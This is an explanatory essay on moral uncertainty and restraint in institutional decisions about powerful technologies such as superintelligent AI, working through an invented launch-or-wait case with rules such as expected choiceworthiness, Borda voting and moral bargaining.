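# Moral uncertainty and moral restraint in institutional decisions about powerful technology

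## What is being decided, and what is uncertain?

Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral view is right. A person may know all the relevant facts about farms and animals and still not know whether it is wrong to eat meat. Governments, laboratories and companies face the same difficulty when they decide whether to build, delay or give up a technology that could harm or benefit everyone and that nobody could take back. They have faced it over the hydrogen bomb, engineered organisms and biological weapons, and now face it over advanced artificial intelligence.

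Suppose that a national authority controls a new technology that would probably cure many diseases and make most people richer, but might also cause a disaster that kills much or all of humanity. The authority can launch the technology now, resolve never to launch it, or wait ten years, pay for research into the dangers, and then hold a review to decide whether to launch. A launch would be irreversible. Assume for now that no other country can build the technology.

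Technologies rarely arrive on a single day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) as arriving in one launch, though he grants that it may come through many small advances and deployments. This simplification makes the trade-off easier to see, and the invented case uses it too.

### Empirical and moral uncertainty

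The authority faces two kinds of uncertainty. Empirical uncertainty is not knowing what the facts are or what will happen. Moral uncertainty would remain even if the authority knew all the facts.

| What the authority does not know about the facts | What it does not know about morality |
|---|---|
| How likely is a launch to end in disaster? | How large a risk may anyone impose on people who have not consented? |
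| How many lives would the technology save, and how soon? | Can benefits to many people make up for the deaths of others? |
| Would ten years of research make it safer? | May the authority let people who are ill today die waiting, so that others are safer later? |
| How many people will live in future centuries if all goes well? | Do people count who will be born only if the authority chooses one way? |

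Tests, accidents and better theory can help answer the questions on the left, but an authority could answer all of them and still not know what to do. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of a government considering a carbon tax. Its members know exactly what the tax would do. It would make people alive now worse off and people living later better off. They still cannot decide whether to adopt it, because they do not know how to weigh one group against the other.

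In practice, factual and moral uncertainty occur together. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) gives the example of COVID-19 lockdowns. Governments did not know how much closing shops and schools would slow the virus, or how it would affect the economy and mental health. They were also unsure whether to maximize total benefit or give individual liberties independent weight, and how to balance the interests of different groups.

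Some questions that look moral are really about unusual kinds of fact, such as whether an AI system can suffer. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, discussed below, treats this question as a moral dilemma, which it is for whoever has to act. But as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out, a person may be confident that only conscious beings have wellbeing and yet unsure whether AI systems are conscious. That person has settled the moral question and lacks a fact, whereas someone who doubts that consciousness is what matters is unsure about the moral question itself. This difference matters for the ten-year wait because a laboratory programme can, at least in principle, reduce the factual doubt, while the moral doubt needs argument and reflection and may outlast any review.

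### Four moral views

Four families of moral view recur in disputes about such technologies, and none corresponds neatly to one of the authority's three options.

Impersonal consequentialism judges an option by the good and bad in its results, no matter who receives them. Utilitarianism, its best-known form, takes wellbeing to be the only good. On the impersonal view, the good of all possible future people counts, including people whose existence depends on the choice. The loss from extinction would then include every life that might have followed as well as the lives of everyone now alive, so even a modest cut in the risk could justify a long delay. The same reasoning counts against giving up the technology permanently if it would make the long future much better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* sets out an awkward consequence of the view. If only the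 total good matters, a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose members flourish, which the philosopher Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion.

According to the person-affecting view, the only effects that matter are those on people who exist now or will exist whatever the authority chooses. Parfit expressed the idea as "what is bad must be bad for someone". Jan Narveson's version is that morality favours making people happy and is neutral about making happy people. Extinction is still terrible on this view because it kills everyone alive, but the absence of later generations adds nothing to the loss. A decade's delay clearly harms the people who die during it. The view is harder to apply to the distant future, because any large policy changes when people meet and conceive children, and so changes who is born. If the authority leaves the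 world poorer two centuries from now, the people living then would not have existed under the better policy, so it is hard to say whom it has harmed.

In rights-based ethics, each person has claims against others that act as constraints, or moral limits on what anyone may do to people even for a better overall result. Smith (2024) observes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* that many philosophers think we have a right against being put at risk of harm as well as a right against harm itself. Launching a powerful technology without people's consent seems to violate the right against risk on a large scale. But driving a friend to the airport also puts strangers at some risk, and hardly anyone thinks that is wrong. One response is to allow risks below some threshold, such as one in a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under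 Uncertainty* describes two objections: any particular number seems arbitrary, and several acts whose individual risks fall below the threshold can together exceed it.

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. An act must be justifiable to each person it affects individually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* stresses that, unlike in utilitarianism, many small complaints cannot add up to outweigh one grave complaint. In the authority's case, a patient whom the technology would cure has a grave complaint against waiting, and a healthy person who wants nothing from it has a grave complaint against launching. The healthy person resembles the entry's imaginary Amish farmer, Jeb, who lives under a flight path, never flies, and dies when debris falls on him. Contractualists disagree about whether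 to judge Jeb's complaint by the tiny risk he ran beforehand or by his death. The answer strongly affects how contractualism judges launching a technology that might kill everyone.

### Renouncing, delaying, limiting

Restraint means declining, delaying or limiting a step that one can take and has some reason to take. An institution that sensibly drops a project because it does not work is not exercising restraint.

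Renouncing a technology is the most complete form of restraint. The computer scientist Bill Joy argued in 2000 for "relinquishment", meaning limits on the development of technologies that are too dangerous. *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, collects possible historical cases. Edward Teller's plans for a ten-gigaton nuclear weapon never got past the design stage, and states abandoned most of the thirty-odd nuclear weapons programmes that they had considered or begun. Maas has since listed about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of them still in need of checking. Some projects ended over cost or bureaucratic quarrels, and by Maas's account only a few cases seem to reflect real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion. The list is therefore better evidence that technologies can go unbuilt than that institutions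 hold back for moral reasons.

A delay can last until a set date or until certain conditions are met. The authority's ten years end on a known date. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific agreement that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. If those conditions are never met, the delay becomes a renunciation, even though no one decided on one.

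Limiting a technology leaves it in use but restricts how people develop or apply it. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes an international regime under which states would forbid training AI systems with more than a set amount of computing power but let people keep using existing ones. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, instead study a cap on how fast a firm may scale up a technology, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. In the invented case, the authority might launch in one hospital system, or for one purpose, if the technology allowed it. The three-option case rules this out by assumption, and a real institution that does the same warrants suspicion.

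### The decision model

To compare its options, an institution needs some account of what might follow from each. A small medical example, which the philosopher Frank Jackson devised, shows the ingredients. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, and Jill cannot tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on uncertainty scores a full cure at 100, a partial cure at 90 and death at −100. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected score of

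0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0,

while A scores 90. Jill should prescribe A, although she knows for certain that it is not the best drug. Waiting ten years may be a choice of this kind. In hindsight an immediate launch or a permanent ban may well turn out to have been better, and waiting could still have been right at the time.

A decision model consists of the options, outcomes, probabilities and people that an institution includes in its analysis. Jill's model includes one patient, but the authority has to decide who has standing, meaning whose gains and losses count. Whatever it decides, the model will leave out some people and some effects.

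Sometimes a modeller leaves considerations out on purpose. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view, which limits the calculation to people now alive, and leaves future generations and digital minds for other work. He states this restriction in the paper's subtitle, "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that the disclaimer is not enough. He fears that policymakers may act on the result without the qualification. The model also does not account for whether people consent to the gamble. Disclosing an omission makes it easier to correct, but someone still has to make the correction.

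Other gaps come from ignorance, since no analyst can list an effect that nobody has thought of. Neolithic farmers could not have weighed their influence on the twenty-first century, because they lacked the concepts to ask about it. Gaps can also come from the way an institution frames its choice. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a decision by the heads of government of the countries that develop frontier AI on whether to sign a treaty halting progress towards superintelligence. The purpose of the decision is to avoid human extinction. If they wrongly continue, the listed harm is the extinction of humanity. If they wrongly halt, the listed harms are a nation's lost benefits and the danger of falling behind countries that do not sign. In the second case, a patient who dies for want of a cure is counted only within some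 nation's lost medical benefits, and people in countries without frontier AI are not listed separately.

The possibility that something matters is not enough reason for a model to count it, because counting it wrongly can also do harm. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes the risks of both errors. People may cause suffering on an industrial scale if they ignore AI systems that can suffer. But if they count AI systems that feel nothing, they may divert effort from beings who do feel, and limits on AI development could deprive many others of its benefits.

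### How these decisions differ from ordinary policy

Governments routinely impose risks on people. In a large population, permitting a technology that pollutes even slightly will almost certainly cause serious harm to some people who never agreed to it. Regulators can ordinarily manage such harms because they occur separately and often enough to count. For example, a road authority can look at last year's deaths and lower the speed limit.

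The authority cannot make its launch decision this way, because a handful of officials would be choosing for everyone on Earth, and any harm would reach everyone at once. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5, with a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge. The driver at least asks the passengers, but Altman, Häggström wrote, had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives were at stake.

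There is little precedent to learn from. Häggström finds one striking example, the first nuclear test in July 1945. Some physicists in the Manhattan Project had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and three of them looked into it. In a report dated 1946, after the test had gone ahead, they judged this very unlikely but ended by calling further work "highly desirable". The atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people in charge did not know that at the time, and a single good outcome is weak evidence of how well they chose.

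Most importantly, a decision about powerful technology may be irreversible, meaning that its effects would be impossible or prohibitively difficult to undo. Koh and Sanguanmoo model this by letting the scale of a technology rise or stay level but never fall. People can learn about a technology's dangers by using it, which risks finding out too late, or by waiting, which delays its benefits. To avoid learning too late, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for a halt before anyone trains an AI system with dangerous capabilities, because researchers cannot reliably predict when those capabilities will emerge.

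Waiting also has irreversible effects, because people will die of curable diseases during the authority's ten-year wait. It does not always keep the choice open, either. *The Closing Window* warns that governments might conclude that further AI development is too dangerous only after they have lost the ability to restrict it.

### Restraint and its victims

People who accept all of these features still disagree about what follows. Häggström argues for restraint because a few people are gambling with everyone's lives, mostly without asking them. In Häggström's view, developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a system, and the current risk of extinction from AI is a double-digit percentage, far above anything tolerable. Häggström concedes that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, since anyone could veto any large project,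 so the reply to Bostrom asks instead for consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

Bostrom answers that restraint also harms people. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and a successful superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, who would also risk death by refusing it. On this view, the authority has no safe option, and anyone who argues for delay must account for the people who will die during it. Critics of a moratorium add that a country that stopped alone would delay innovation and give China an advantage.

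The two positions are slightly closer on policy than the rhetoric suggests. Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tries, the best course is to move quickly until the capability exists and then pause briefly before full deployment, which is a form of restraint. Part of the remaining disagreement is empirical, about how likely disaster is and how fast research can reduce the risk. But the two would still disagree even if they settled those numbers. Bostrom's calculation can favour a launch at a risk of extinction that Häggström would refuse outright, because it counts only people now alive and takes no account of whether they have agreed.

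## How can a decision-maker act when unsure which moral view is right?

Bostrom and Häggström each argue from a moral position, but the authority in the invented case may not have one. Its members might lean towards the person-affecting view, think there is a good chance that the rights-based view is right, and be unable to dismiss the impersonal view, but they still have to choose whether to launch, wait or renounce.

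Philosophers who work on this problem usually start from two sets of numbers. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1. Choiceworthiness is how strong the reasons for an option are according to a given moral view. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the authority has the credences in the top row and that the options score as follows:

| | Person-affecting (0.45) | Impersonal (0.25) | Rights-based (0.30) |
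|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 100 | 40 | −100 |
| Wait ten years | 70 | 100 | 0 |
| Never launch | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The scores already account for uncertainty about the facts, such as the chance of disaster. The person-affecting view favours early cures, the impersonal view favours a safer long-term future, and the rights-based view upholds people's claim not to be put at risk without their consent. The rights-based view ranks waiting below a permanent ban because waiting may end in the same launch. The example assumes that the authority has no credence in contractualism, which keeps the table small.

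If one of these views is true, one option is right, but the authority does not know which. The rules in this section instead address what a rational and conscientious decision-maker with these beliefs would choose. MacAskill and colleagues call such an option "appropriate".

### Following the likeliest view

The simplest rule, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to act on the moral view the decision-maker considers most likely to be right. The authority considers the person-affecting view most likely, so under this rule it would launch.

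This rule has a serious flaw, because its verdict depends on how one counts theories. Suppose an adviser points out that the person-affecting view has two versions, which disagree about a few rare cases but both favour launching. The authority finds them equally plausible and gives each a credence of 0.225. The rights-based view, at 0.30, is now the favourite, so the rule forbids the authority from ever launching, even though the authority is as confident as before that launching is best.

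Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, reply that two views are versions of one theory only if the decision-maker is certain never to face a case where they prescribe different things. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate a problem with this criterion using a character, Tracy, who is almost certain that benefits to the worse off count for more but is unsure exactly how much more. She has 1 per cent credence in each of 98 slightly different theories of this kind, and 2 per cent in utilitarianism. Utilitarianism is therefore her favourite theory, so under the rule she must follow it in a case where she is 98 per cent sure that it gives the wrong answer.

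A better rule, My Favourite Option, is to choose the option most likely to be right. It adds up the credence in all the views that favour each option, so splitting one of those views into variants doesn't change the total. In the authority's case, launching has a total credence of 0.45, never launching 0.30 and waiting 0.25, so the authority would launch under this rule too.

Neither rule accounts for how much is at stake. Waiting is 30 points worse than launching if the person-affecting view is right, but launching is 100 points worse than waiting if the rights-based view is right. Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, describe someone with 60 per cent credence in consequentialism and 40 per cent in a view on which killing is very wrong even when it does moderately more good. They think this person should not kill if doing so would have only marginally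 better results, because a 60 per cent chance of a small mistake is better than a 40 per cent chance of a grave one.

The sensible choice can be one that is certainly not the best, as it was for Jill. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Susan, who is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while a third is slightly wrong on both. It seems clear that she should take the third. A rule that always picks an option ranked first by some view would never select it.

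### Weighing credences against stakes

Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) is the rule of choosing the option whose choiceworthiness, averaged over moral views by credence, is highest. For the authority the sums are:

Launch: 0.45 × 100 + 0.25 × 40 + 0.30 × (−100) = 25

Wait: 0.45 × 70 + 0.25 × 100 + 0.30 × 0 = 56.5

Never: 0.45 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.30 × 50 = 15

Waiting ranks first by a wide margin, even though it is the option least likely to be best, because it gives up fairly little according to the person-affecting view and avoids what may be a grave violation of rights.

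Multiplying every rights-based score by ten changes those scores to −1,000, 0 and 500. The expected choiceworthiness of launching falls to −245, that of waiting stays at 56.5, and that of never launching rises to 150, so MEC now selects never launching. If the person-affecting scores are multiplied by ten instead, MEC selects launching, which has an expected choiceworthiness of 430, compared with 340 for waiting.

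The rights-based view need not have changed. With either set of numbers, moving from launching to waiting is twice as great an improvement as moving from waiting to a ban. The two sets are like Celsius and Fahrenheit, which describe the same temperatures on different scales. The authority may be able to use the view to compare the sizes of these improvements, but the view does not obviously settle whether launching would be a greater wrong if the rights-based view were true than waiting would be if the person-affecting view were true.

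This is the problem of intertheoretic comparison, and many philosophers have thought it defeats the whole approach. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of killing one person to save fifty. A utilitarian thinks the killing is required and a believer in strict rights thinks it is forbidden, but there is no obvious way to tell which of them has more at stake. Edward Gracely called attempts to weigh importance across theories "ultimately meaningless and fruitless", and Derek Parfit described the problem as fatal. Extreme views can also dominate, because a high enough score can outweigh a tiny credence.

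Some theories lack even an internal scale for how much worse one act is than another. On Kant's view, as MacAskill and colleagues read it, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which gap is bigger. A decision-maker can't average such a ranking because it gives only the order of the acts.

### Three replies to the problem of comparison

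MacAskill and colleagues answer that the right rule depends on how much information the moral views supply. They recommend MEC when stakes can be compared across views, and argue that this is often possible. For instance, two forms of utilitarianism that differ only over whether animals count seem to agree about the value of human welfare, which gives them a common unit. *Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney 2017) proposes looking for such common ground in the content of the theories, including the deeper claims that explain their verdicts. This works best for closely related views. The person-affecting and impersonal views plausibly share a unit, since both count the welfare of people now alive, but the rights-based view does not obviously share one with either.

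They favour variance normalisation when each view has its own scale but there is no common unit. For each view, the authority subtracts the average score from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. It then averages the results across views, weighted by credence as before. The standard deviations are about 42 for the person-affecting view, 41 for the impersonal view and 62 for the rights-based view, so the procedure shrinks the rights-based scores the most. The aim is to give every view equal influence before weighting by credence. Multiplying a view's scores by ten also multiplies their standard deviation by ten, so the normalised scores stay the same.

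For views that only rank the options, the proposal is to use a voting method, the Borda count. With three options, an option gets 2 points from each view that ranks it first, 1 point for second place and 0 for last. Each view's points are multiplied by the decision-maker's credence in that view. Waiting ranks first on the view with credence 0.25 and second on the other two, so it scores 0.45 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.30 × 1 = 1.25.

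| Rule | Launch | Wait | Never | Choice with rights-based scores times ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEC | 25 | 56.5 | 15 | Never |
| Variance normalisation | 0.02 | 0.55 | −0.57 | Wait |
| Borda count | 1.15 | 1.25 | 0.60 | Wait |

All three rules favour waiting at first, and only MEC's recommendation changes when the scores are multiplied by ten. If the larger scores express the same view on a different scale, a rule should ignore the change. But if the authority now believes that violating rights is ten times as serious as it had thought, compared with losing lives to delay, the Borda count and variance normalisation discard important information.

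MacAskill and colleagues argue for the Borda count over other voting methods partly from the case of Julia, a judge who is very confident that a murder suspect is innocent but knows that a crowd will riot if she acquits him. She has 35 per cent credence that convicting him is the best option, 34 per cent that a retrial is, and 31 per cent that acquitting him is. Under My Favourite Option, which selects the option most likely to be best, she would convict a man she believes is innocent. The Borda count instead selects a retrial, which she is certain is at least the second-best option.

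Voting theorists often prefer methods that elect the option that beats every other head-to-head, when there is one. These methods would also work for Julia and for the authority, for whom waiting beats launching by 0.55 to 0.45 and beats a ban by 0.70 to 0.30. But with some sets of credences, becoming more confident in a moral view can change the outcome to an option that the view ranks lower. The Borda count avoids this problem.

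The Borda count has its own defect, which MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge. Its result depends on how one divides up the options. Suppose the authority lists "launch on Monday" and "launch on Tuesday" separately, and every view very slightly favours Monday. With four options, the points run from 3 to 0. Monday now scores 2.15 and waiting scores 1.80, so the authority launches because the launch was listed as two options. An institution that used the Borda count would need a firm rule about who may write the list.

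Normalisation is sensitive to the list of options in a different way. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is unsure whether animals matter. He can fund cash transfers to poor communities, a leaflet campaign for veganism or a project against an infectious disease. Suppose he is evenly split between the two views and adjusts their scales so that both have the same range from best to worst. The disease project then wins. A fourth application arrives, for migraine research that involves injecting rats with randomly chosen chemicals. It is hopeless on either view, but it widens the range of the view on which animals matter. Adjusting the scales again therefore shrinks the differences among the good applications on that view, and the cash transfers win instead. As a remedy, the paper suggests setting the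 scales using only options that no other option beats on every view.

### Bargaining between moral views

A donor who is unsure which cause matters most can divide the money, but the authority cannot carry out 45 per cent of a launch. Dividing money can also be foolish. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) describe Jane, who is torn between a view on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating people is bad. If she gives half her savings to a fertility programme and half to contraception, the two gifts cancel out. Both views rank malaria nets above achieving nothing, so she should buy nets instead. Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that Jane should imagine a representative for each view and ask what they would agree on.

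Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make this precise with a formula that the mathematician John Nash devised for bargaining between people. The formula needs a disagreement point, meaning what each party gets if the talks fail. One takes each view's gain over that point, raises it to the power of the credence in that view, and multiplies the results:

N(option) = (gain on view 1)^credence 1 × (gain on view 2)^credence 2 × …

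The formula selects the option with the highest product of gains, and an agreement must leave no view worse off than the disagreement point. Because the formula multiplies gains instead of adding them, the views' scores don't need a common unit. For example, multiplying the rights-based scores by ten increases every product by the same factor, so the ranking of the options doesn't change.

Suppose that, if talks fail, each view gets its own worst score (0, 0 and −100). Launching then gains nothing on the rights-based view, and never launching gains nothing on the other two, so both products are zero. Waiting gains 70, 100 and 100, and its product is about 85, so the authority waits.

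But moral views do not actually negotiate, so no fact settles what would happen if negotiations failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates for this starting point, including "doing nothing", and the choice among them can determine the outcome. If doing nothing means never launching, the rights-based view starts at 50 and would be worse off under either alternative. It can therefore veto both, and the authority must renounce the technology. Another candidate is a lottery in which each view's favourite option has a chance equal to the credence in that view. With that starting point, and with lotteries allowed as agreements, the formula selects a lottery with roughly a 95 per cent chance of waiting and a 5 per cent chance of launching at once, which few people would want a government to use.

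Bargaining also gives different answers depending on which choices are considered together. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between utilitarianism, on which the donation matters far more, and common-sense morality, on which the killing matters far more. Under the formula, if she takes the choices separately, she tosses a coin for each. If she takes them together, she refuses to kill and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, which is almost ideal on both views. MEC gives the same answer either way, provided the two issues do not affect each other. An institution that uses bargaining can therefore reach a different decision about a launch when health spending and research funding are part of the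 same deal.

Nick Bostrom first suggested the moral parliament, a looser version of the idea. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that a lottery will decide the result and that each option's chance will equal its share of the vote. This gives even a large party a reason to make concessions to a small one. In fact the option with the most votes wins, so there is no risk of drawing an option that hardly any delegates support.

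In the authority's parliament of a hundred, the person-affecting view has 45 seats, the impersonal view 25 and the rights-based view 30. If everyone votes for their first choice, the person-affecting delegates expect a result worth 0.45 × 100 + 0.25 × 70 = 62.5 on their own scale. They value a guaranteed wait at 70, and the other two parties also prefer it to the lottery, so all three have reason to agree on it. The agreement would have to be binding, because once the others had committed to waiting, the person-affecting delegates could expect 83.5 by voting to launch. Newberry and Ord do not give rules detailed enough to settle such points, and they concede that a full specification might be as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

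The parliament's advantage over MEC is that it favors compromise. Newberry and Ord object that MEC tends to choose options that are excellent on one view and barely tolerable on another. In the authority's case, MEC does choose the compromise, which is waiting, but only because waiting scores well. If waiting's average score fell below 25, MEC would switch to launching, even if every view still found waiting acceptable.

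The preference for compromise has drawbacks, though. A parliament that makes decisions one at a time can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and can end up with a series of choices that every delegate thinks is worse than some other series. Negotiating all decisions together would avoid this, but nobody could carry that out. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add that their bargaining formula rates a weighted coin toss between two extremes as highly as a real middle course, which is not what people who favor compromise want. In 2019 they tentatively preferred a version of MEC, but in the published paper (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2024) they leave the question open.

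### Can MEC justify a decision to the public?

A different objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the numbers. Van de Poel develops the lockdown example into a choice between no lockdown, a partial lockdown and a full one. The government is unsure whether to be guided by utilitarianism, by a theory of social justice that puts the most vulnerable first, or by a libertarian theory that permits limits on freedom only in the face of imminent danger. The figures are hypothetical:

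| | Utilitarian (0.3) | Social justice (0.5) | Libertarian (0.2) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 |

MEC selects a full lockdown, but the government would struggle to justify this to a shopkeeper who has to close. Van de Poel thinks that anyone who imposes a risk on others should at least be able to cite the moral reasons for doing so and explain why, on balance, they favour the decision. A government that followed a single theory could do this, for example by saying that the lockdown protects the people most at risk. A government that used MEC could point only to the result of a sum. That sum mixes the strength of the reasons with the government's confidence in whole theories, so nobody can see how strong the reasons themselves are. Trading some reasons off against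 others is not the problem, since any sensible justification may do that.

Van de Poel rejects two possible defenses of MEC. The first is that following the procedure is enough to justify a decision, as it is when a government carries out the result of a vote. He replies that elections have a democratic legitimacy that one decision-maker's credences lack. The second is that MEC is worth using simply because it makes right decisions more likely. Philosophers dispute whether it does, and he doubts that a better chance of being right would be worth losing the ability to explain one's decisions.

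He finds the alternatives unsatisfactory too. Some philosophers think decision-makers should ignore moral uncertainty because anyone who thinks hard enough can discover moral truths, and ignorance of them is no excuse. But a person may think hard and still not know. Although My Favourite Theory lets decision-makers give reasons that the public can understand, it requires them to disregard their doubt once they have picked a theory. In the lockdown case, it also leads to a full lockdown.

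The Borda count selects a partial lockdown. Van de Poel objects that adding points from different theories assumes that the points are comparable, which was the original problem. This seems too quick, because the points record only places in a ranking, and one can calculate the same result from credences in the theories and head-to-head contests between the options. But he is right that the method makes a substantive assumption, because it treats every step down the ranking as equally important in every theory.

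In pairwise comparisons, a partial lockdown beats no lockdown and ties with a full one. If the government instead chooses the option most likely to be permissible, no lockdown and a full lockdown tie. To use this rule, it must first decide where utilitarians would draw the line between permissible and impermissible, which is partly arbitrary. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst score is least bad, selects no lockdown, but only because of the libertarian theory, in which the government has the least credence.

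So each of the three policies has support from at least one rule. Van de Poel concludes that it is a mistake to begin with a formula, and argues for deliberating about the reasons instead. The answers vary partly because of the example, in which the leading options are close under most of the rules. In the authority's case, waiting wins under MEC, the Borda count and variance normalisation. Still, an institution cannot assume that the rules will agree in its own case, and if they disagree it could pick the one that gives the answer it wanted.

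### The case for MEC

The strongest argument for MEC is that people already accept this way of reasoning about facts. Jill, choosing among her drugs, considers both how likely each outcome is and how much it matters. People reason the same way whether they are unsure about biology or engineering, and MacAskill and colleagues ask why moral doubt should be different. The reasoning also works for truths that could not have been otherwise, which is what moral truths are, if there are any. The thousandth digit of π is such a truth, but someone who has not worked it out should treat the chance that it is a 7 as one in ten, and pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if it is.

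In another of their examples, Sophie is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is sure that it would be wrong if chickens were persons, but unsure whether they are. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If factual doubt called for caution and moral doubt did not, she would have to find out which kind she had before deciding, which seems absurd. Institutions are often in Sophie's position. An authority that is unsure whether a risk is acceptable may not be able to say how much of its doubt is about the risk and how much is about what makes a risk acceptable.

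Kaczmarek and colleagues point to a weakness in the analogy. A gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, but rival moral views may have no common unit of measurement. MacAskill and colleagues account for this limit by recommending MEC only where the stakes are comparable. The objection therefore justifies using the rule less widely, but it doesn't favour My Favourite Theory where comparison is possible.

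The authority also doesn't need to know exactly how the different theories' scores compare. With the other scores fixed, waiting remains the best option if the rights-based scores are multiplied by anything from zero to about 3.8, if the person-affecting scores are raised by a factor of up to about 3.3, or if the impersonal scores are rescaled by any amount. People who could never agree that a violation of rights is worth exactly 100 points might agree that it is not four times as serious as the table implies. If they cannot agree even on that, they at least know from the calculation what they need to debate.

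The same exercise partly answers van de Poel. The authority can explain its decision without citing a total. It can say that people will die because of the delay and that this counts heavily against waiting, but that it is waiting because there is a substantial chance that exposing everyone to the risk without their consent would be a grave wrong. These are moral reasons, and people who disagree can dispute each of them. The explanation does mention the authority's confidence in a moral claim, but officials often mention their confidence in factual claims, as when an engineer explains that a bridge is closed because it might collapse, though it will probably hold. The explanation doesn't show why the public should be bound by these particular credences, and MEC doesn't specify whose credences an institution should use.

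## Does moral doubt favour holding back?

In the authority's case, MEC favours waiting largely because launching might be a grave violation of rights. Some philosophers generalise from such cases, arguing that if a step might be seriously wrong, and refraining at worst forgoes a benefit, then doubt alone favours refraining. *Practical ethics given moral uncertainty*, an essay from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares such steps to speeding round a blind corner. The road is probably clear, but a driver should still slow down, because hitting someone would be far worse than arriving late.

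### The moral-risk argument

Applied to the authority, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Launching might be a grave wrong, and the authority cannot rule this out.
2. If launching is in fact permissible, an authority that refrains only forgoes a benefit.
3. A substantial chance of committing a grave wrong matters more than a larger chance of forgoing a benefit.
4. So the authority should refrain.

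Whether premise 3 holds depends on the numbers. Let c be the credence that acting is wrong, W the size of the wrong if it is one, and B the benefit lost by refraining if it isn't. MEC favours refraining when

c × W > (1 − c) × B.

In Barrett and Schmidt's killing example, where c is 0.4, refraining is best if the wrong (W) is more than one and a half times as large as the benefit (B). A killing easily meets that test when the benefit is marginal. But if the killing would save a great many lives, B might be nearly as large as W, and a credence of 40 per cent would then be too low to make refraining best. At a credence of 10 per cent, W has to be more than nine times B, and at 1 per cent more than 99 times.

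Barry and Tomlin, in *Moral Uncertainty and the Criminal Law*, illustrate the third premise with an empty swimming pool. Jane thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a child is in it. She plainly should not start filling it just because it probably contains nobody.

The argument can also support a standing rule. Barrett and Schmidt suggest that a government might do best never to torture, even if it thinks torture could be right in some very rare emergency, because it is much more likely to torture wrongly than to refuse wrongly. A laboratory that reviews hundreds of experiments could adopt a strict rule for the same reason. The case for such a rule is weaker for the authority, which will face the decision to launch only once.

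Barry and Tomlin also describe a case where the argument's conclusion seems too strict. Suppose Jane is 99.9 per cent sure that abortion is permissible, has 0.1 per cent credence that it is a very serious wrong, and is certain that continuing the pregnancy is permissible. If only moral reasons count, B is zero, so even this tiny credence is enough to forbid the abortion. People would then have to obey the strictest moral view they could not rule out. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this result by counting every kind of reason, including the burden on a woman of pregnancy, childbirth and giving up a child. B is then well above zero, so a small enough credence is not enough to forbid the abortion.

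### When refraining may be wrong too

The second premise is the weakest for the authority. If the authority waits, people will die whom the technology would have saved. Most people think letting someone die is less serious than killing, but they can hardly be certain of it. If the two are equally bad, a long delay might be as grave a wrong as a reckless launch. On the impersonal view, permanently renouncing the technology could also forfeit a vast and flourishing future. The authority therefore risks a grave wrong whatever it does, unlike the driver at the corner, who loses only a few minutes by slowing down.

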